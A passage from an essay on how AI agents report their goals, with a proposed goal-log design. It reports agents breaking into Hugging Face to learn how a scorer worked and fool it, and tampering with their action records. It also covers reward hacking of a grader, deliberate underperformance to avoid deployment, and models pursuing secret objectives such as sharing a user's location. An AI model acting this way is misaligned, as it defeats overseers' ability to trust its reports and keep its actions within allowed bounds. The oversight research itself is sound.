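Models can also stick to an earlier answer because it is attributed to them. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then asked for a final answer, sometimes adding advice from an invented second model. They either showed the model its first answer or hid it behind "xx".

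The model changed its answer 13.1 per cent of the time when it could see its first answer, and 32.5 per cent when it couldn't. Kumaran and colleagues call this choice-supportive bias, a term from research on people. The bias disappeared when they told the model that the first answer came from a different model. It then changed the answer 33.2 per cent of the time with the answer visible and 31.3 per cent with it hidden.

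In an easier task, picking the even number out of two, the researchers sometimes replaced the model's first answer with the wrong one. The model changed the substituted answer 74.5 per cent of the time, compared with 8.8 per cent when its real answer was visible. It therefore wasn't simply copying its earlier answer, and the bias seems to matter most when the model is unsure.

The finding by Kumaran and colleagues might help explain why an agent's report would lean towards its plan, if it does, since the agent wrote the plan in its context. But answering a question about latitude is very different from summarising an hour's work, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. Researchers could check this explanation by labelling the plan as another agent's and seeing whether the summaries follow it less.

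### Rewarding confessions

OpenAI has tried scoring a model's account of its work separately from the work itself, to avoid rewarding the account for looking good. After finishing a task, the model writes a "confession" covering what a good answer should have achieved, whether its own answer did so, and any doubts or judgement calls. The training rewards the confession only for honesty, and the model keeps its reward for the task even if it admits to cheating.

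Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why a model that cheats on a task might not learn to cheat on the confession too. If the model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a programming problem and a 50 per cent chance of fooling the grader with a fake solution, cheating has the higher expected reward. But once it has cheated, it can easily show how. If a false denial fools the confession grader half the time and an honest admission convinces it 80 per cent of the time, the honest admission has the higher expected reward.

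One of their experiments used a grader that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences of prescribed lengths, for example alternating between 12 and 18 words, and it learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. As training went on, the grader missed more of these failures. The same grader also scored the confessions, yet they became more accurate, until almost all were correct.

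In a later comparison, the researchers used tests that differed from the training. Training made the model more likely to admit that it had failed an objective by misbehaving. There was little to improve when it had behaved well, because even before training it rarely reported a failure falsely.

Training seemed to make confessions worse in one test, where the model read that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50 per cent. In most of the failures, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues describe these cases as borderline, but the missing reason is what matters to a user who wants to know what the agent was trying to do.

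Models also confessed less reliably when they had been confused than when they had misbehaved on purpose, which makes sense because a model can't confess a mistake it doesn't know it made. Barak and colleagues suggest that a model may use activations from the original task while it confesses, which would give it an advantage over an outside reader. They hadn't yet tested whether it confesses more accurately about its own work than about another model's.

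A monitor reading the confession was often worse at detecting whether a hint had influenced an answer than one reading the chain of thought, though confessions helped in some tests. A confession follows a fixed form, so it may leave out a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

### Admitting to a hidden objective

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, tried a much smaller intervention on GPT-4.1, which newer models have since replaced. They wrote 385 school-level questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, making 770 short conversations. The model gave the wrong answer in half of them, and in all 770 it then said truthfully whether its answer was correct. Training on these conversations taught the model to make some mistakes and admit them.

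They then gave the model tasks lasting 20 to 150 turns, with instructions to pursue an objective and keep it secret. In one task, it had to book travel for conference visitors using only American Airlines, even though other flights were much cheaper. In another, it planned a day trip while sharing the user's location with an outside email address. The researchers questioned the model afterwards.

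Before training, the model always denied having a secret objective, so its F1 score was 0. After training, the score was 0.98, and the model confessed at most 1 per cent of the time when it had no such objective. The researchers divided each objective into three details and recovered between 28 and 100 per cent of them, depending on the task, compared with none before training. When they gave the model an innocent cover story, the results stayed the same in three of the four tasks.

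Practice at admitting wrong quiz answers transferred surprisingly far, but the secret objective was in the context the whole time, so the model only had to be willing to repeat it. The untrained model was lying, and training made it lie less. The result doesn't show that a model could report a goal it had learned in training rather than read in its context. The trained model also admitted to its objective whether or not it had carried it out, so its confession described its instructions more than its actions.

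The training didn't make the model less likely to pursue the secret objective. The model's answers were least reliable on questions about harm. Li and colleagues suggest two reasons for this. Some objectives, such as booking expensive flights, weren't obviously harmful, and earlier training may have made the model less likely to describe itself as harmful or unsafe.

### When training changes the behaviour being explained

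Training a model to describe its behaviour can change that behaviour, so the descriptions may become out of date. This concern also applied to models that had learned to report the weights behind their choices. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found that descriptions can remain accurate as behaviour changes under some conditions.

Researchers recorded how Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint such as "Hint: A". They then trained it to predict how its answer would change if the hint were removed. They penalised it for departing from its original answers during this training, but its behaviour still changed somewhat. On new questions, its predictions matched its original behaviour about 78 per cent of the time and its behaviour after training 88 per cent of the time, although all its training examples described the original behaviour.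 Before this training, its predictions were right at most 18 per cent of the time, even with a few examples in the prompt.

Cases where the old and new behaviour differed are more telling, because a prediction couldn't match both. The model's predictions favoured its current behaviour in 79 per cent of these cases. The figure was 82 per cent for questions about moral judgements of people's stories and 63 per cent for questions about refusals of requests.

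The model seems to have had some advantage over an outside observer in describing itself. Guo and colleagues trained another copy of the original model on the first model's answers and correct descriptions of them. This copy described the first model less accurately than the first model described itself. They also replaced activations on one question with activations from another. When this changed the answer, it usually changed the description in the same direction, and the correlation between the two effects was 0.89. This suggests that the answer and the description depend partly on the same internal computation.

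The model could also describe behaviour it learned later. The researchers taught it answers to nonsense questions without teaching it to describe those answers. It still correctly predicted the effect of removing the hint in 90.5 per cent of cases, and in 79.8 per cent of cases for nonsense questions it had never seen.

The method can fail. Without the penalty for changing its answers, the model's behaviour changed more, and its descriptions fitted the old behaviour better than the new. When the researchers deliberately made some of the training labels wrong, the effect appeared if at least 70 per cent of the labels matched the model's current behaviour, but accuracy collapsed at 60 per cent. Yet labels from a Llama model still produced the effect, with accuracy falling to 69 per cent, even though they agreed with Qwen's own on only 53 per cent of questions. Guo and colleagues accept that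 they can't fully explain when the effect occurs. The method also needs behaviour that varies, because a model that refuses almost every harmful request can learn to say "I would still refuse" without examining anything.

A model that describes itself accurately in one area may not do so in another. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) studied models that had learned to misbehave broadly after training on narrow material, and found that with some training material, the models' descriptions of themselves did not match their behaviour.

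In Guo's experiments, each model learned to answer one kind of question about a part of the prompt the researchers had chosen. It never had to find the cause of its behaviour itself, as an agent would if a user asked why it edited a test. Questions of the trained kind could still be useful, because a user could ask about the agent's goal fairly directly with "would you have edited the test if it had already been passing?", though Guo and colleagues didn't try questions like that.

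## How should an AI system log its goals?

A goal log would record what an agent says about its goals before it acts, such as whether it would edit a test that was already passing. These answers would be better evidence than ones a user asks for afterwards, because the agent couldn't have fitted them to what it went on to do. Programmers have long built agents whose goals anyone can look up, but those agents choose their actions very differently from language models.

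### Agents whose goals are data

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is an older kind of software agent that keeps its goals in a form programmers can read. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) defines the agent's beliefs as what it takes to be true about the world, its desires as the states of the world it aims at, and its intentions as the desires it has adopted for active pursuit. As in Bratman's account of people, desires may conflict, but intentions must be consistent with one another. According to *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020), BDI agents typically also log their past mental states and actions, and an algorithm can select an explanation from that log.

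*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) illustrates this with an agent whose goal is to get coffee. It can get poor but free coffee from the kitchen with its own staff card or a colleague's, better free coffee from Ann's office if she is there, or good coffee from a shop if it has money. The programmer writes these options as a tree, with the goal at the top, the ways of achieving it below, and single actions at the bottom.

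Suppose the agent fetches its own card and gets coffee from the kitchen, and someone asks why it fetched the card. The program starts at that action and climbs the tree, collecting the goals above the action, the conditions that made this option possible or ruled out another, and the options the agent passed over. This produces six factors. The agent wanted kitchen coffee, a staff card was available, it had its own card, and Ann was out. It also preferred its own card to a colleague's, and kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

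When asked why the agent fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, the program omits any factor that doesn't bear on the difference. It answers only that the agent had its own card and preferred to use it.

An explanation drawn from the tree can't include a goal the agent didn't have, because the agent uses the same tree to choose its actions. It can still contain a small rationalisation, because the basic version of the program reports a preference whenever the agent passed over an available option. If the agent had picked its own card at random from the two, the program would still report that the agent preferred that card. Winikoff notes that programmers can make these preferences more precise by storing values in the tree.

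*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) cites earlier work by Hindriks and others on a "why did you do that?" button for people who use robots. Winikoff found that giving explanations had no clear overall benefit, and that in some situations a full explanation was worse than none. He also found some evidence that people preferred shorter, contrastive explanations and that these increased trust.

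A scaffold could imitate a BDI agent's goal by storing a sentence such as "repair the parser" and adding it to a language model's context at every step. But a BDI agent's program looks up the goal to choose the next action, while a language model only receives it as more text. In Shkolnikov's trading experiment, a stated objective sometimes pushed models towards the answer that defeated it. The goal in a language model's log is therefore a report that someone still has to check.

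*Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) computes intentions for agents whose workings nobody can read, and proposes a short set of questions that explanations should answer. The questions include what the agent intends to do now, how it plans to do it, why it is taking this action and why it isn't taking another. An agent could answer most of these in its goal log before it acts.

### Records of events

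Most proposals for recording what machines do concern events. In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed fitting robots with an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder, to store what the robot sensed and relevant parts of its internal state. IEEE 7001, a technical standard from 2021, defines testable levels of transparency for different groups, such as users and accident investigators. Once the European Union's rules for high-risk AI systems apply, Article 12 of its AI Act will require those systems to be able to record events automatically, but it won't require them to record their goals.

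*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) discusses activity logs, which record some of an agent's inputs and outputs, and an "agent card", which could list the agent's permissions, its tools and the goals its user has given it. The agent's own goals may differ from those on the card. For example, an agent told to repair a program may be trying only to make a test pass, and the card would still list repairing the program as its goal.

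Records of events also leave out facts about responsibility. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) reviewed 63 public artefacts about agents, including benchmarks and engineering notes. It found clear evidence of monitoring or traces in 37 and partial evidence in another 23. But a record that an agent used a tool doesn't show who authorised it, or whether anyone independently checked the result.

*Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes matching oversight to how strongly a system behaves as if it had intentions. The proposed scale averages scores from 0 to 4 for purpose, foresight, initiative, persistence and coherence. A hypothetical system that drafts contracts scores about 3.0, which is in the second-highest of five levels. Chiappetta and Mahari recommend structured logging and approval checkpoints at moderate levels, and stronger measures above that. They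 say that nobody has yet validated the scale. It measures how much a system's behaviour is organised around goals, not which goals they are, so both parser agents could get the same score.

### Inferring a motive from the records

An incident in July 2026 shows what investigators can learn about motives without a goal log. Some agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and chains of thought. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents had posted on a message board OpenAI hadn't sanctioned. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both nonprofits.

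The agents had two plausible motives for the break-in. OpenAI first reported that they broke in to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

The agents' behaviour supports this conclusion. Before the attack, they had already found a way to produce the answers the test asked for, and many were confident that nobody could solve their task as intended. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers. This is close to the test of guaranteeing an outcome, although nobody arranged it. The agents carried on after they had the answers, so they must have wanted more than the answers.

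The agents' activity around the break-in also fell after it had produced little that would help them trick the scorer. This is weaker evidence, because many of their runs had ended by then.

To work out why the agents joined the attack, the investigators relied more on what the agents had written. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but joined because they thought the group's research would be useful and because they were inclined to help their "peers". Investigators often can't tell from a transcript alone whether such reasoning is accurate.

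In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts Wijk and colleagues evaluated, an agent managed at some points to run a different command from the one recorded. All the cases they saw were small. Agents that explained why they wanted to tamper with transcripts said they meant to deceive the scorer, not people.

There was far too much text for three people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes them admitting that they noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have detected any. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Wijk said the AI analysis was often swayed by the reasoning of the agents it was examining, and called it "very credulous".

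METR wants future investigations to establish agents' motives and whether they would have behaved worse in other circumstances. According to The Decoder, it also wants outside investigators to be able to run the models. Investigators who rerun a model in different circumstances can answer questions they couldn't answer by reading alone, and a goal log would give them a specific claim to test.

### What each field is for

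The design below is an inference from evidence on people, models and records. Researchers have tested some of the ideas behind it separately, often for other purposes.

Each log entry needs a time and an author, which the scaffold should add so that the agent can't backdate the entry. The time shows whether the agent stated a goal before or after choosing an action. Trial registries have shown how useful dated records are for human researchers. The author matters because the user's request, the agent's interpretation of it and a later instruction from another agent may all differ. The log should also record who approved an action, since ordinary traces tend to omit this.

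An agent should log its goal as the outcome it is working toward, not as its next step. Both parser agents could truthfully log "repair the parser", though only one of them aims for a working parser once the tests pass. It would help to also log the most tempting alternative and why the agent rejected it. This borrows Winikoff's contrastive question, since the two agents would have different answers to "why repair the parser instead of editing the test?" Winikoff tested such answers on agents with explicit goals, so we don't know how accurate they would be in a language model's log.

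The log should next state an observable result that would count as success. A goal such as "improve date handling" would be too vague to check against the outcome, just as some trial registrations were too vague to compare with the published paper. The agent also must not be able to produce the result by altering the measure, as it could by editing a test if success means that all tests pass.

There is some direct evidence that a list of required results helps people check an agent. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people used three kinds of summary to judge whether a web-browsing agent had answered questions correctly. One kind was a checklist of what had to be true for the answer to be right and what the agent had assumed.

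| Summary | Correct judgements when the agent was wrong | Average time, all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of steps | 39% | 391 seconds |
| Text with linked evidence | 52% | 390 seconds |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 525 seconds |

Each format had its own tasks, only two of which had wrong answers, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. But people's comments fit the pattern, because those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. A list of plausible steps can reassure a reader just as a plausible reason can.

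The log should also state what would make the agent stop. This includes when it would give up on the goal. For example, if the repair would change how other programs work, the agent might stop and ask the user. The log should also state when the agent would stop because its goal had been achieved without its help. For example, the agent could write that it would stop if the parser already worked, but not merely because the tests passed. This turns Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention into a prediction about the agent's own behaviour, which an experimenter can test by arranging either situation.

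Agents should add dated amendments when their plans change, and the scaffold should never let an amendment overwrite the original. This is meant to prevent later accounts from presenting a new aim as the original one, which is also a problem in clinical trials. Agents need not stick to their first plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents often dropped planned steps without any sign that their work needed more correction.

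An agent should also log the assumptions it makes during the work as amendments. In another of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies, people had an agent work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three of the users noticed. Only two people noticed that it had also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which changes the price. People who later saw a list of assumptions praised the feature, and some used it to find errors.

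The scaffold, not the agent, should record actions. This isn't completely safe, since some agents in the Hugging Face incident made the recorded command differ from the one that ran, so a second record held elsewhere would help. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies whose tools an agent uses could keep their own logs, which an investigator could compare with the scaffold's.

Finally, each claim about an outcome should link to the action that verified it. One of Grunde-McLaughlin's participants used an agent to order a pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The agent logged that it had added three items to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. A link to the cart, rather than to the agent's own statement that it had added the fries, would have exposed the mistake.

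*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) applies a similar rule in its test set for automated oversight. Each description of an important decision rests on one or two pieces of direct evidence, which together must support every factual claim in it. The evidence also has to be easy to reach. *HANSEL* (2026), a paper on web-browsing agents, points out that when sources and traces appear separately, users have to work out the connection themselves. For instance, if the agent found a hotel by sorting and filtering a list, a link to the page may open without those settings.

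### The parser repair as a log

Here is how the log might look for an agent repairing a parser that misreads dates. The user has supplied 12 sample files with known dates.

| Time | Written by | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | User | Task: one test fails. Repair the program. |
| 10:04 | Agent | Goal: the program reads dates correctly. |
| 10:04 | Agent | Success: the parser returns the right dates for all 12 samples, and all tests pass. |
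| 10:04 | Agent | Would stop if the parser already read the samples correctly. Would not stop merely because the tests passed. |
| 10:04 | Agent | Rejected: changing the test to make it pass, which would leave the parser broken. |
| 10:11 | Scaffold | Action 1: changed the parser file. |
| 10:13 | Scaffold | Action 2: ran the samples, 12 of 12 correct. |
| 10:14 | Scaffold | Action 3: ran the tests, 39 of 40 passed. |
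| 10:16 | Agent | Amendment: the failing test has the day and month in the wrong order. Goal unchanged. Requests permission to correct the test. |
| 10:20 | User | Approves changing that line. |
| 10:21 | Scaffold | Action 4: changed one line of the test file. |
| 10:22 | Scaffold | Action 5: ran the tests, 40 of 40 passed. |
| 10:23 | Agent | Claims: the parser reads all 12 samples correctly (action 2). All tests pass (action 5). |

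An ordinary action log would show that the agent changed two files, one containing a test. This log also shows that the parser read the samples correctly before the agent changed the test, and that the user had approved the change. The agent therefore probably didn't edit the test to avoid fixing the parser.

The log still doesn't prove that the agent wanted a working parser. An agent that wanted only to satisfy the user's checks might have written the same entries and taken the same actions, because the samples and the approval left it few other options.

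### Putting the log to the test

One test involves telling the agent that its goal has been met. The experimenter saves the files and the context at 10:04, after the agent has written its goal, and starts many copies from that point. Some copies then receive a message that a colleague has changed the failing test and all the tests now pass, though the parser is unchanged. The others receive a similar message about an unrelated test, so that the interruption alone can't explain a difference between the groups.

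If the log is accurate, the first group should still repair the parser. If most of them stop while the others carry on, the logged goal was probably incomplete. They might also have stopped because they took the message to mean that the colleague was handling the problem. Varying the message's wording, or making the tests pass without sending a message, would help rule this out.

The number of copies matters because the same agent can behave differently from run to run. Even if all 20 copies keep working, the true chance of stopping could be as high as 14 per cent, since at that rate 20 runs would contain no stops about 5 per cent of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

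Ward and colleagues have tried the basic method on GPT-4 in simple conversations. Applying it to an agent's goal log extends their work.

A second test is to change the situation and see whether readers can use the log to predict what the agent will do. The experimenter might unlock the test file, make the repair much harder or take away the samples. One group of readers predicts the agent's next action from the action log alone, and another group also sees the goal entries. If both groups predict equally well, the goal entries added nothing that readers couldn't have worked out from the action log.

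A third group should read goal entries that a different model wrote for the same task. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations from other models were nearly as useful as a model's own. A goal log could likewise help readers by describing what any sensible agent would do, without revealing much about the agent that wrote it. Their results came from single questions, so the figures may differ for long tasks.

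The last test attributes a false goal to the agent. After the agent finishes the work, the experimenter replaces the goal entry in its context with "make the tests pass by the quickest means" and asks the agent why it chose that goal. The agent may object that this wasn't its goal, or it may defend the choice. In a second version, the original entry stays in the context and only the question contains the false goal, so the agent could find the mistake by reading the entry.

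Wu's experiments suggest that both versions are worth running, because some models accepted a false account of a choice they could still see, possibly to agree with the user. An agent that objects may only have noticed that the false goal doesn't match its actions, which another model could notice too. If the agent defends the false goal, that is mainly evidence against its later explanations, and the entry it wrote at 10:04 might still be a good guide to what it did.

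All these tests assume that the agent behaves in a staged run as it would in a real one. Chiappetta and Mahari warn that systems may behave differently in use than under evaluation. Mixing the tests into ordinary work would reduce this problem, though users would have to agree to it.

### When the log changes the agent

Giving reasons can change what people choose, and logging a goal may likewise change what an agent does later. Developers can measure this effect by running the agent with and without the log and comparing its actions.

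A goal log can be worth keeping even if it changes the agent's behaviour. If writing "the program reads dates correctly" makes an agent more likely to repair the parser, most users will be pleased. Each entry also only has to describe the agent that wrote it. But the log becomes misleading if developers switch it on for tests and off in daily use, because the tests would then cover a different agent from the one people use.

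The scaffold could keep the goal entry from influencing the agent's work by having a separate copy of the agent write the entry and hiding it from the copy that does the work. But the two copies might choose different goals because of random sampling, and the entry would no longer be a report by the copy that acted. There seems to be no way to guarantee that a first-hand report has no effect on the agent.

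Rewarding the log is riskier, because training could teach an agent to write entries that please the grader, as it can with a chain of thought. The agents in the Hugging Face incident researched ways to fake their transcripts because they wrongly believed that a scorer would read them.

The safer options are to leave the goal entries out of training or to reward only their accuracy. OpenAI's experiments with confessions suggest that a separate reward for honesty can work in some settings. Mayne and colleagues propose rewarding explanations for their predictive value, an approach that could also apply to goal logs but has not been tested on them.

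Logs can also compromise privacy. An agent's goals can reveal a company's plans or a person's medical worries, and Chan and colleagues note that some business customers already get services that keep no record of inputs and outputs. They suggest collecting more detail where the risk is higher, and limiting who can see it and how much of it they can see. Software could also monitor an agent as it works without storing anything, but that would leave no dated entry to compare with a later account.

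### Who will read it?

A goal log is of little use if nobody reads it, and people often don't read what agents produce. In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four software engineers use a coding agent. All four paid close attention at the start, and most read the agent's plan carefully. Once the agent began to write and run code, two looked away from the screen. Afterwards, none could say how many functions the program contained, and only two understood what the first function did.

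A sample of four people can't show how common this is, but larger studies report similar findings. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite interviews in which 17 developers described their oversight as spot-checking and quick judgement. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners said they skipped the reasoning that agents displayed because reading it took too much time or attention. One thought that following it closely would turn him from a user of AI into "more of a maintainer of AI".

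Checking an agent less closely can be sensible. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) decided how closely to check an agent based on the stakes, the time they had and their confidence in it. However, some also said they had reduced their oversight without noticing at the time.

It would therefore make sense to show users the goal, the result that counts as success and the stopping condition before the agent starts work, when users are most likely to read them. After that, the scaffold could interrupt users only for amendments that change the goal or need approval. This is an inference from what the engineers paid attention to, and nobody in that study used a goal log.

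A clearer display can also make people too confident. In their final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave 12 new participants the agent's ordinary trace for some tasks and an improved display for others. The improved display listed requirements and assumptions, each linked to the relevant evidence. A green tick marked each requirement the agent had apparently met.

| | Ordinary trace | Improved display |
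|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

With so few participants, the differences in accuracy and time could easily be due to chance. The rise in misplaced confidence was larger, and it is worrying because people who feel sure have little reason to check again.

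The researchers created the ticks by hand from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the display showed a tick. In a goal log, a tick should depend on the scaffold's record of a check, such as running the 12 samples after the last change to the parser. Claims without such a check should be marked as unverified, and the display could put them at the top so that someone who reads only the first few lines will see them.
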